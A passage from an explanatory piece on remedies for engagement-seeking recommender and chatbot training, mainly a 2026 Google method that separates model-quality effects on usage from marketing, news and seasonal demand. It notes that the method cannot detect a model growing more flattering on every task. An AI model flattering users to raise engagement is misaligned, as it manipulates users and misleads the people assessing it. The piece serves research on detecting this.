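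Myopic recommenders have long been in use, but the other four training remedies have much less of a track record than Google's comparison. The experiments described here tested them on simulated users, toy tasks and, for hindsight, people shopping for invented products. Newer work is aimed at deployed chatbots. *Identifying Model Quality Effects on User Engagement* (2026), from Google, tries to separate the effect of a better model from marketing, news coverage and seasonal demand. A new version may improve a lot at coding and only a little at writing, so if quality is the cause, people who mostly code should increase their use more than people who mostly write. The researchers validated the method on synthetic data. It could help show that growth in use comes from better answers, but if a model became more flattering on every kind of task, this difference between users wouldn't appear. Detecting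 that change would still require a group of people who hadn't yet got used to the model.
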